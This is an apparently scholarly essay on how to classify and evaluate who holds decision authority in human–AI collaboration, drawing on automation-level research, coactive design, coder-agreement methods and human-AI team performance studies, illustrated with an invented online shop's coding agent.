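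The naval design also shows why recording the stages isn't enough. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe safety-critical actions as "human-approved", but their detailed specification lets such an action go ahead when a visible countdown expires, even if nobody has approved it. To capture this possibility, a coder would have to record the default as well as the operator's role in approving dangerous actions.

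### The conditions in which people decide

*Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) proposes a Human Authority Index to rate the conditions people need to exercise their authority. For example, an inspector responsible for checking parts may be too tired to look properly. The index's three main dimensions are decision clarity (whether people understand their role, the system's reasoning and when to intervene), cognitive sustainability (whether they can keep up with the demands and maintain their skills), and psychosocial safety (whether they feel in control, find the work meaningful and can raise concerns without fear of blame). An appendix adds a fourth dimension, work design (whether designers built the system to support human authority), and divides the four into 14 items worth 100 points in total.

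Chirgwin illustrates the index with an invented control room for driverless mining trucks. In the poor version, operators watch more than 20 trucks that stop or change route without explanation, and nobody has told them when to step in. In the good version, operators see an explanation of what a truck has done and can choose to observe, intervene or escalate. Near-miss reports rise by 34% after the redesign, but this figure is also invented. Nobody has yet validated the index.

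Chirgwin presents this dimension as a rating of the quality of human authority within a given allocation, so it does not classify the allocation itself. The rating does capture differences that matter. For example, two mines can give operators the same right to stop a truck, while only one has let them practise in the past year. But operators can stop practising without any change in who may decide, so a team should record practice alongside the classification and update that record more often.

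The single score is harder to justify. The ability to override the system is worth 8 points, so a mine where nobody can stop the trucks could in principle score 92. In practice it would probably lose points elsewhere, but a good score for working conditions could still offset part of the loss. Chirgwin allows assessors to change the weights, which would reduce the problem but not remove it, so reporting the items separately would be safer.

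The 9A framework of Zheng and colleagues is for both describing and assessing science that people and AI do together. It has nine concepts in three layers.

| Layer | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Organisation | The activities needed, the actors who perform them, and who has authority over each consequential action |
| Coordination | Awareness (who gets which information), accountability (a traceable record of how proposals and objections were handled), and adaptability (when to change the arrangement) |
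| Evaluation | Achievement (results and costs), attribution (which effects come from the arrangement), and assurance (how strong the evidence is) |

The organisation layer describes the arrangement, the evaluation layer is for judging it, and the coordination layer does some of both. Zheng and colleagues apply the organisation layer to existing systems. In Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a scientist selects which ones go on to experiments. In AutoResearchClaw, AI agents can move through the stages of a project by themselves, but at certain checkpoints a researcher decides whether they continue. Both systems keep a human in charge of an important step, but the scientist in Co-Scientist chooses the direction, while the researcher in AutoResearchClaw mainly permits or stops the work. Listing who has authority over each action shows this difference, although such a list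 is again a finer version of locus.

Awareness, meaning what information each decision-maker sees, is another dimension. Two scientists may have the same right to select hypotheses, while one sees only the AI's ranking and the other also sees the objections to each hypothesis. The second is in a much better position to disagree with the ranking. However, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a software critic might judge a claim more independently without seeing the original researcher's full interpretation.

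The framework uses "accountability" in a narrower sense than usual, because a complete record can show who proposed, examined and accepted a result without settling who must answer for it. Zheng and colleagues have not tested the framework in real research, and they warn that explicit review and record-keeping add overhead that small, low-risk tasks may not justify.

### Dependence instead of division

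All these proposals treat authority as something to divide. Coactive design, a rival approach, starts from how people and machines depend on each other. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the second cannot otherwise know what the options were.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, distinguish hard dependencies, which the parties must manage to do the work at all, from soft ones, which offer a chance to do it better. A robot that can't open a door needs help. A robot that can cross a room alone may still benefit from a warning about a wet floor. To support either kind of help, a design has to provide enough of three things:

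- observability: each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state, the task and the surroundings
- predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning
- directability: each party can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning

Designers use a table to work out how much is enough. They break the work into small tasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources each one needs. They then assess whether each possible performer can do the task reliably, and whether anyone else could make the task possible, more reliable or more efficient. In one example, a robot can avoid obstacles but can't reliably judge whether it could drive through some of them, which a person can judge better. The person therefore has to see the obstacle, her answer has to change the robot's route, and the robot has to ask her predictably before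 it goes on.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a simulated disaster-response competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One task was to pick up a hose with a humanoid robot. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't verify its grasp and the script didn't let the operator check it. Letting her approve each step wasn't enough, since any failure meant starting again with a new script, so the team then let her change, repeat or skip steps.

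In the five competition runs of this task, the robot used about 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but according to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five runs without the option to set single joints. Someone classifying the team only by the level of detail the operator usually used would therefore miss an option the team needed in those three runs.

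The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is good evidence that the chance to intervene mattered in the hose task, but weaker evidence for the method, because the 26 teams also differed in skill and software. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Robot builders still use it. The 2026 thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* bases its interfaces for writing and supervising robot behaviour on coactive design.

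*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) makes dependence easier to count by defining it as a pair of actions by different agents in which the effect of one is a precondition of the other. For example, there is one dependence when an agent puts down an onion that another needs for cooking. It counts as constructive if it contributes to the goal and the agents aren't just passing the onion back and forth. This definition captures hard dependencies well but would presumably miss many soft ones, such as a warning that is useful to the cook but not necessary.

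Observability passes the test for the same reason as awareness, and the two are similar enough for one dimension to cover both. Suppose the online shop's developer can veto any release from either of two agents. One shows her its plan and test results as it works, and the other shows her only the finished code. Her rights are the same with both agents, but with the first she can find a mistake before the agent builds on it.

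Predictability also distinguishes systems, but a coder has to watch an agent for some time to judge it, so it belongs with the ratings of quality. Directability overlaps heavily with authority but is broader, because it includes suggestions that the other party may ignore. Coactive design does not determine whose decision stands when the developer and the agent can influence each other but still disagree about a release. It is therefore a poor replacement for locus, although it is much more useful to a designer deciding what to build.

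### What the extra questions cost

Five additions pass the test and describe the arrangement itself: the default, the timing of the check, who is accountable, whether the decision is reversible, and what each party can see. The three-part scheme has 12 possible profiles, with three values for locus and two each for dynamics and granularity. Adding these five dimensions, even with only two values each, would raise the total to 384. Zhang and colleagues classified the behaviour of 106 systems, which would average almost nine per profile in the three-part scheme. With 384 profiles, most would be empty, and a researcher would rarely find two systems that differed in only one respect.

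Having 384 possible profiles is less of a problem for a single team, which needs to describe only its own, but answering the questions takes time. The discount-code repair involved 11 decisions, so three questions about each would take 33 answers and eight would take 88. Most of the extra 55 answers would be wasted on decisions such as how to write a function, where the tests catch most mistakes and nobody outside the team is affected. If the shop asked the five extra questions only about releasing and withdrawing software, it would need 43 answers.

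Researchers could also ask fewer questions by choosing only the extra ones that fit their comparison. A study of how students learn to ask for help needs to record the default, but may not need to record who would be accountable for a wrong hint. A study of who gets blamed for a bad release needs to record accountability and reversibility. This makes results harder to combine across studies, unless researchers also report the answers to the original three questions and say which decision those answers describe.

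## Are the dimensions independent, and do coders agree on them?

Coders might be able to guess a system's dynamics from its locus. Zhang and colleagues call locus, dynamics and granularity "fundamental, orthogonal dimensions", which implies that they can't. But Zhang and colleagues adapted two agency dimensions from Holter and El-Assady, who write that their own design space "is not completely orthogonal".

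"Orthogonal" literally means at right angles, like north and east on a map. For a classification, it can mean either of two things. Two dimensions are logically independent if every answer to one question can occur with every answer to the other. They are statistically independent if knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other among real systems. A sample of 100 invented systems shows the difference:

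| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-centric** | 45 | 5 |
| **Shared** | 15 | 35 |

All four combinations of locus and dynamics occur, so the definitions don't rule any out. But 70% of the shared systems are dynamic, compared with 10% of the human-centric ones, so a system's locus is a good indicator of its dynamics.

Holter and El-Assady's remark is about logical dependence, and it covers all nine of their dimensions. Some dimensions apply only to some systems. If no agent in a system adapts, for example, there is nothing to record about how it adapts. Allocation likewise applies only when the distribution is mixed. They regard this as a reflection of how complex collaboration is, which is fair, and a classification can reasonably include dimensions that apply only in some cases.

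Zhang and colleagues removed part of this dependence when they redefined distribution as locus. Because locus concerns primary authority, a human-centric system can still let the AI decide some things some of the time, and it makes sense to ask when it does so. One can imagine a system that fits each of the scheme's 12 profiles. The dependence remains at the ends of the spectrum, because authority can't move if a person always decides everything. It also appears in their account of image generators, where they write that the locus "can be dynamic". A coder can't assign a single locus to such a system without first picking a moment.

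They don't test statistical independence, and readers can't test it from their appendix either. Their description of typical workflows suggests a correlation, since they say control in text-based work is often shared and may be managed through dynamic allocation. The claim of orthogonality is therefore roughly right as a point of logic, but it has no statistical support. A correlation wouldn't make the scheme useless, but it would make some comparisons impossible. If nearly every shared system in a sample is also dynamic, a researcher can't tell which feature explains a result.

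### Authority as a function

Neither team writes its scheme mathematically, but a little notation helps to show why the dimensions get in each other's way. Let D be the set of decisions in a piece of work and T the period it covers. Authority is then a function that names the deciding party for each decision at each time:

A(d, t) = the party that settles decision d at time t

Its value can be the human, the AI or both. The three dimensions describe different features of this function:

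- Locus summarises its values, for example as the share of decisions that each party settles.
- Dynamics describes whether and how its values change over time.
- Granularity is the choice of D, the set of decisions on which the function is defined.

Locus is therefore undefined until someone chooses D and T, much as a company's average wage is undefined until someone decides whether to count cleaners hired through an agency.

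Dynamics also depends on D. Suppose a person drives a car in the city and the AI drives it on the highway. If D contains one decision, how to drive, the deciding party changes during the trip. If D contains two decisions, how to drive in the city and how to drive on the highway, the same party makes each one throughout. Two coders who agree on every fact about the car could therefore disagree about whether authority changes.

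The function doesn't record who may change it or whether the party it names has any real influence. If one party proposes and another can veto, the coder needs either a separate function for each power or a rule for which power counts as making the decision.

### Coding the shop's agent

Suppose the repair of the discount codes involves one decision about the goal, which the developer makes, and five about the plan, which she and the agent make together. The agent then makes 200 edits by itself, and the developer decides whether to release the result. That is 207 decisions in four phases. The answer to "who has primary authority?" depends on what the coder counts:

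| What counts as one decision | Developer | Both | Agent | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice, including each edit | 2 | 5 | 200 | The agent, 97% |
| The same, but all edits to one file count once (10 files) | 2 | 5 | 10 | The agent, 59% |
| Each phase | 2 | 1 | 1 | The developer, 50% |

The agent decides 200 of 207 matters but leads only one phase in four. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers.

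Weighting decisions by importance is a possible remedy, but someone has to choose the weights. If each edit and each planning decision counts as 1, the goal and the release must each count as 100 for the developer's total to equal the agent's. A weight of 100 seems reasonable for a release that could shut down the shop, but another coder might choose 20 and conclude that the agent is in charge.

Suppose the team adds a rule that the agent settles the plan alone when the developer is offline at night. The agent then decides 205 of 207 matters and leads two phases, as many as the developer. The developer has lost her entire say over the plan, but the agent's share of decisions rises only from 97% to 99%. The number of phases each one leads shows this change much better.

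A full coding also needs a few facts about the release. The agent can't release anything without the developer's approval, and silence counts as refusal. The developer sees the plan and the test results, and the team holds her accountable for faults. The agent reports each edit after making it.

| Dimension | Coding |
|---|---|
| Level of automation (1978 scale) | 7 for the edits, 5 for the release |
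| Distribution | Mixed |
| Allocation | Pre-determined, since the team fixed the night rule in advance |
| Locus | By day, human-centric if the coder counts phases and AI-centric if she counts edits |
| Dynamics | Static by definition, although authority over the plan changes hands at night |
| Granularity | The developer decides at a high level (the goal) and a fine-grained one (the release); the agent makes the edits and, at night, the plan |
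| Default for the release | No reply means no release |
| Timing of the check | Before the release |
| Accountability | The developer |
| Reversibility | The team can withdraw a release but can't recover lost orders |
| What the developer sees | The plan and the test results |

Coders would disagree little about most rows. They would disagree most about locus, where Zhang and colleagues' definition adds another possible answer. The developer here must approve everything before it reaches customers, so a coder who goes by ultimate authority can call the system human-centric without counting anything.

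### How the 2025 review was coded

Testing whether coders agree requires having them label the same cases separately and comparing the results. For Zhang and colleagues' review, two researchers jointly coded the 134 papers and settled disagreements by discussion as they went. This is a sensible way to produce one set of labels, but the labels don't show how often the definitions left the two researchers in disagreement. The methods section and appendices give no figure for agreement.

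The coders' task was also hard. According to the appendix, they recorded both the forms of agency discussed in a study and those in its system. A paper that discusses dynamic control but describes a tool with fixed roles could therefore count as dynamic, static or both.

The five patterns of AI behaviour give more direct evidence of a problem, because the review's summary and its detailed description define "passive" differently, as they do "semi-active". In the summary, passive AI acts only when the user invokes it, but in the description, it subtly influences how people deal with each other.

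A program that translates code on request is passive according to the summary but semi-active according to the description. The detailed examples of passive agency include an AI that affects how the members of a band work together, but this AI might fit any pattern in the summary, depending on what triggers it.

The appendix doesn't resolve this. The detailed description gives three examples of passive systems, but none is among the eight papers the appendix lists as passive. Four of those eight also appear under all the other patterns. The coders may have recorded every pattern they found in a paper and then picked a main one for the published count, but the review doesn't explain how they would have picked it.

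These patterns describe initiative, so the confusion doesn't prove that coders would disagree about locus, dynamics or granularity. But those three dimensions get only a short paragraph each, and the examples for locus conflict with its definition. Anyone who wants to use the scheme should first measure how well coders agree.

### A language model as the coder

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which a language model labels conversations and researchers see only grouped results. One label was the degree of human agency, on the five-level Human Agency Scale.

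Of the conversations it could place on the scale, the model classified 72% as led by the human with the AI assisting, and 18.2% as handled by the AI alone or with minimal human input. These more autonomous conversations made up 58.7% of those about creating presentations, but only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

#### What the labels measure

The model's instructions define "human leads, AI assists" as a case where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". But the AI can need a person's input even when that person decides very little. For example, a user might ask for a cover letter, tell the chatbot which job it is for when asked, and send the letter unread. This fits the definition because the chatbot needed her input, although the chatbot chose nearly everything in the letter. An engineer who writes a complete specification in one message and accepts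 the result might count as giving minimal input, although she made every important decision. A coder who relied on the category's name instead of its definition could reverse both labels.

The difference between medical guidance and presentations may arise partly because a chatbot can't advise on symptoms that nobody has described, so people have to keep supplying information whether or not they decide anything. Coders also can't identify "equal partnership" from a single transcript, because its definition requires the pair to outperform either party alone.

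The 72% looks less like close direction given other labels in the same study. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the entire output at once, the lowest level on a scale of how far they broke a task into steps. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that most people think of the work as autonomous delegation. That fits with human-led collaboration if users set the goal and leave the steps to the AI, the same split as in the shop. A single agency label for a whole conversation can't record that split or a change in who has authority partway through.

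#### How well the labels were checked

The researchers checked each kind of label by coding ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and comparing their answers with the model's. The model was 56% accurate at first, and they then rewrote the instructions until it got all the sampled conversations right.

A score of ten out of ten is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting that score on a fresh sample. These samples weren't fresh, because the researchers had used the same conversations to improve the instructions until the model got a perfect score.

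They also tried the labels on 10,000 WildChat conversations, to see whether the model used the whole range of categories or put nearly everything in one. This test can reveal labels that distinguish nothing, but it doesn't detect errors, because a model that chose categories at random would do extremely well on it. They added a sixth point to three of the numerical scales because the model tended to choose the middle of five.

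Privacy rules kept Shao and colleagues from checking any label against the Claude.ai conversations, and they expect a small number of errors. Random errors could not explain a gap as large as the one between presentations and medical guidance. They also conclude that the task alone doesn't determine how much agency people keep, because they found variety within each kind of task. That conclusion is plausible, but mislabelled conversations would produce some variety even if every user behaved alike.

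A better check would have two people and the model label a new sample separately. It would also have to allow for luck, because one category is so common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, does this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the levels are grouped into human-led (72%), AI-led (18%) and everything else (10%), two coders assigning labels at random in these proportions would agree in 0.72² + 0.18² + 0.10² = 0.56 of cases. If real coders agreed on 80% of cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 80% rate looks much better because it includes chance agreement.

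The study also left out Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, so its results provide little evidence about work in which an agent makes 200 edits between user decisions.

### Asking about each part of a delegation

Testing whether dimensions are statistically independent requires rating the same cases separately on each dimension. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI about their preferences in this way. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health, for a total of 2,601 task ratings. For each task, participants said how much of it they would want an AI to do, how much collaboration it would need, and how far the AI should lead if they did it together.

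Some answers to these three questions were more closely related than others. On a five-point scale, people who wanted one point more AI leadership also wanted the AI to do 0.20 points more of the task, after adjusting for trust, the area of life and other factors. The corresponding figure for collaboration was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. For example, people thought learning and medicine needed about the same amount of collaboration, but they wanted to hand over more of the work in learning.

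So a person who wants an AI to do most of a task may still expect to be closely involved. The collaboration result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was about how much collaboration was needed for success. Wheeler and colleagues treat the answers as how much collaboration people wanted, but someone can believe a task needs her help and still wish it didn't.

The survey also had separate questions about personal data reaching third parties and about the AI inferring sensitive facts. The answers had a correlation of 0.91, so the researchers averaged them into one measure. If coders rated locus and dynamics for enough real systems and found a correlation that high, researchers would have a good reason to merge those dimensions too, even if their definitions allow them to vary independently.

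Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people also judge final authority separately. The evidence is weaker here because no rating question covered it. It comes from written answers about how the AI should do the task, given only by people who wanted the AI to do at least some of it. One person wanted help with appointments but kept the final decision, telling the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People explicitly kept review, approval, choice or the power to override in only 8.8% of the usable answers, while 48% were requests for the AI to perform the task or produce the result. Many more people might have kept final authority if the survey had offered that option.

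One researcher coded all 2,156 usable answers and discussed unclear ones with the team, so there is no second set of labels for measuring agreement between coders. Some answers are ambiguous. The codebook's example of human oversight is a person who would have the AI check a leak and then "make sure everything looks right". She might mean that nothing happens until she agrees, or only that she would check afterwards.

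### A short coding procedure

Coders can't avoid all such disagreements, but they can keep them on record. For a system like the shop's agent, a workable procedure is:

1. **List the decisions first.** Agree on what counts as one decision and which period to cover before anyone assigns a label.
2. **Record powers before summaries.** For each decision, write down who may start, approve, veto or reverse it, and under what conditions this changes.
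3. **Code separately.** Two people work from the same documents without talking to each other, and may answer "can't tell".
4. **Calculate locus in two ways.** Count single decisions and then phases. If the answers differ, report both.
5. **Report agreement for each dimension.** Give the percentage and kappa from before any discussion, and keep the original labels.
6. **Sort the disagreements.** Coders may have read the facts differently, the definition differently, or counted different decisions.
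7. **Test any new definition on new cases.** The cases that led to the rewrite will nearly always fit it.

Suppose two coders follow these steps for the shop by day. They agree on the goal, the edits and the release, but not on the remaining phase, the plan. One codes it as shared because the agent drafts it, and the other codes it as the developer's because she can reject it. Their notes from the second step show that they have the same facts, so they disagree about whether a party that can only propose has a share of the authority. They can settle that by adding one sentence to the definition, then testing it on a different agent.

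## Does the classification predict how well a team performs?

Coders can agree on every label for a system without being able to predict how well the team will perform. A dimension predicts performance if knowing where a team falls on it helps forecast the team's accuracy or its human members' workload, awareness of the situation, or ability to take over after a failure. Most of the evidence concerns level of automation, which researchers have varied in experiments for decades.

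### More automation, until it fails

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage of the work, such as analysing information, or if it also takes on later stages, such as choosing an action. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree and by result, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (the result always falls as the degree of automation rises) to +1 (the result always rises with it).

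| Measure | Experiments | Average match with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine work and hurt when the automation failed. The National Academies call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. The evidence on workload is the weakest, since the average effect is just short of statistical significance and two experiments found a much higher workload with more automation.

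The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. This would be important for classifying authority, because the machine starts to decide at roughly that point. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But going by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

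Intermediate levels of automation still involve the trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which adding automation was free of risk. The National Academies write that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

Endsley adds a claim about reliability, which the National Academies quote as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Suppose that full automation gains the online shop 10 more per release than close supervision when the agent works, and loses it 200 more when the agent fails. If 2% of releases fail, the advantage of full automation is

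0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 per release

A better agent fails on only 1% of releases, half as often as before, but the developer is now so inattentive that each failure loses 600 more. The advantage drops to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 600 = 3.9. If each failure lost only 300 more, the advantage would rise to 6.9. Endsley's claim is about awareness and readiness, so it doesn't determine whether the advantage rises or falls. It does mean that two teams at the same level can differ in how well they recover because one has a more reliable agent, and the level doesn't record that.

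### Does this hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most participants in these experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. They list those four along with one of their own, in which licensed operators used a full nuclear plant simulator.

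| Participants | Routine performance | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | −0.82 | 0 |
| Military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | No result |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | +1 |

The table shows no pattern, and the nuclear operators were more aware with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the level of automation has little predictive value in complex work. That is a fair reading, but a zero in the table means only that an experiment found no significant difference, which can easily happen with a small sample. There is even less evidence on failures, since only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The lumberjack effect therefore has decent support from studies of novices, but almost none of the studies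 in this set tested it on experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that complex systems have a level of automation. If nobody can identify a system's level, nobody can use it to predict performance. They quote an aviation report on airlines that adopted a strict hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't form a single order.

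### Level and timing in one experiment

Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was switched on. According to the National Academies, the level mainly affected people's awareness, while the time under automation mainly affected their workload and willingness to take risks.

The experiment appears to be the one in Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people ran a simulated control task while monitoring a gauge. The automation worked at one of five levels, from "batch processing", in which a person makes the decisions and the computer carries them out, to full automation. It was on for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the time. The level accounted for a significant part of the differences in awareness and in performance on the main task. The share of time it was on had little effect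 on either, but it affected workload and performance on the gauge task.

This is the best argument in the older literature for recording what the automation does separately from how long it runs. A manager might change how long it runs to relieve an overloaded operator, or change what it does out of concern for the operator's awareness.

The two effects were not additive, however. Batch processing gave the best performance overall, and so did leaving the automation on all the time, but a different level worked best when the automation was always on. Someone who added separate scores for each dimension would have picked the wrong combination.

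The direction of the effect on awareness is also uncertain. In the pooled results, awareness rose slightly with the degree of automation in the 2004 experiment (+0.26) but fell on average across experiments. Knowing that the level of automation affects awareness is much less useful if a higher level can either raise or lower it.

The experiment also did not test dynamics in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The experimenters seem to have set the schedule for the periods of automation, so all the conditions would count as static. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also called *Adaptive automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed research on automation that responds to the situation. They found that such automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators notice and recover from failures, but the research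 on this was limited.

### When do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They reported effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better.

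| Human and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, when creating something | +0.19 |
| The human alone, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

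People usually did better with an AI than without one, although the measured gain may be somewhat inflated because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour such results. People and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than either alone on creative tasks, but that gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between creative tasks and decisions was still statistically significant.

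People made the final decision in over 95% of these systems, so almost all of them had a human-centric locus. But the results of combining the human and the AI ranged from a clear gain to a clear loss, depending on which was better at the task, and locus can't explain differences between systems that share it. The data also can't show whether another locus would have worked better. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average of +0.22 is too uncertain to conclude much from (the plausible range is −0.42 to +0.87).

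One set of experiments in the collection suggests why relative skill matters so much. The experiments varied only the task and kept the procedure, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI also know better when to trust it. A rough calculation supports this. If the human's and the AI's mistakes are independent, both are right on about 59% of the birds (0.73 × 0.81) and exactly one is right on another 36%. To reach 90% accuracy, a team that keeps every right answer they agree on has to choose correctly in about 86% of the cases where only one is right. Always siding with the human would be right in 61% of those cases. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation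 gives 60% for the team and 69% for always siding with the AI. Whether having the final say helped or hurt therefore depended on how well people could use it.

Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence, which are often added to interfaces, made no significant difference on average. But results varied greatly between experiments, and much of the variation remains unexplained even after Vaccaro and colleagues account for the task and for whether the human or the AI performed better alone.

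These experiments are old by AI standards, and about 85% of the results are for choosing between set options. Few involve anything like a coding agent that works by itself for an hour. The newer used-car experiment, from 2026, fits the pattern, because people who made the final decision did worse than the AI's advice would have done alone. If the pattern persists as AI improves, human-centric teams will fall behind the AI alone in more kinds of work. That is an extrapolation, though, and people might learn to defer to the AI, or designers might give them only the parts they do better than the AI.

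Studies of the same level of automation can also reach different results, so the level alone may not predict much. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found a less than ideal mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

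### More choice for learners

In education, the most important outcome is what people can do once they stop using the software. In *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, Xie, Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned 79 novice programmers to one of three versions of a program that teaches Python. The novices used it over a week and then took a test.

| Who chooses the next exercise | People | Median exercises completed (of 43) | Median test score (of 39.5) |
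|---|---|---|---|
| The learner, with recommendations and skill estimates | 25 | 43 | 23.5 |
| The learner, without them | 23 | 43 | 23.0 |
| The software | 31 | 29 | 21.8 |

Learners who chose for themselves completed many more exercises, but the versions made no detectable difference to test scores. The versions' average scores differed by less than one point after Xie and colleagues adjusted for confidence and previous courses. Learners' backgrounds predicted their scores much better than the version did. Those who had taken a programming course before had a median score of 29, compared with 21.5 for the rest, and those who started out more confident in their programming also scored higher.

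The study had too few people to rule out an effect of choice on learning. Each estimated difference between versions has a margin of error of about five points, so the true effect could be as large as that of a previous course. The software's group also reached a similar score with a third fewer exercises. The extra exercises may have taught little, or the software may have chosen more useful ones.

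The effect of choice may also depend on the learner. Several low scorers who could choose described getting lost, and one would have preferred the program to assign her next lesson. Some high scorers who were assigned exercises by the software wanted an overview of the course and more freedom to explore. If choice helps strong learners and hurts weak ones, the average effect can be close to zero.

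*The Right Kind of Help* (2025) points out that many researchers test students only while help is available, so they would miss effects on learning. It compares three kinds of programming help for elementary school students and also examines how well the students solve problems on their own afterwards. This resembles measuring an operator's performance after the automation fails. In both cases, the team's results during normal use can hide that the person has lost a skill or never learned it.

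### Separating the arrangement from everything else

Organisations don't assign authority at random, so comparisons between real teams can be misleading. Suppose that any team repairs 95% of easy faults and 60% of hard ones, whoever has authority. A shop lets its agent decide alone on 90 easy faults and 10 hard ones, while a developer decides on 10 easy faults and 90 hard ones. The agent's success rate is 91.5% and the developer's is 63.5%. The difference of 28 percentage points could be mistaken for an effect of the agent's authority, but it comes entirely from the agent's larger share of easy faults.

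Differences in human skill and AI accuracy can distort the comparison in the same way. A firm that trusts an accurate agent may give it more authority, so AI-centric teams would look good because they have better agents. Human-centric teams could also look good because of their members' skill, since veterans may keep more authority than beginners do. Random assignment, as in the Python study, solves this problem within an experiment, but the result still applies only to the AI and the people who took part.

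Performance also depends on what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that drivers who turn to other tasks become less aware of their situation than they would be in manual driving, whether they use adaptive cruise control or highly automated driving. A highly automated car allows more distraction, but two drivers with identical cars can differ a great deal in how distracted they become.

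The effect of granularity is also hard to isolate because people who give less detailed input usually get more help from the machine, as they did in the experiments with playbooks and writing assistants.

### The experiment that would test the dimensions

A direct test would vary locus, dynamics and granularity independently on one task. Two studies are partial precedents, but neither covers all three dimensions. Kaber and Endsley combined level with timing. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) studied both who has the authority to switch automation on and which stage of information processing it supports.

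For the shop, the task could be to repair a series of faults in a copy of the checkout, with one version of the task for each of the scheme's 12 profiles.

| Dimension | What differs between the versions |
|---|---|
| Locus | For most of the session, the developer's decision stands, both have to agree, or the agent's decision stands |
| Dynamics | Authority moves when the situation calls for it, or on a timetable fixed beforehand |
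| Granularity | The developer has her say on the plan, or on each edit |

Each team that transfers authority on a timetable should copy its transfers from a team that transferred authority in response to the situation. Both teams then spend the same time with each party in charge, and only the reason for the transfers differs. In all 12 versions, the agent should write a full plan and every edit, so that a developer who has a say only on the plan doesn't also get more help. When the agent has the final say, the developer can still comment on the plan or the edits, but the agent may overrule her.

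The researchers would randomly assign working developers to the versions and measure:

- how many faults the team repairs correctly
- how heavy the developers say their workload is
- how well they answer questions about the code and the agent when the session pauses without warning
- how they cope when the agent introduces a serious mistake or goes offline
- how well they repair a similar fault alone a week later

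The researchers would need some developers to work without the agent throughout, and the agent to attempt the faults alone. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a version outperforms the developers alone or the agent alone, whichever does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did worse on average in this comparison.

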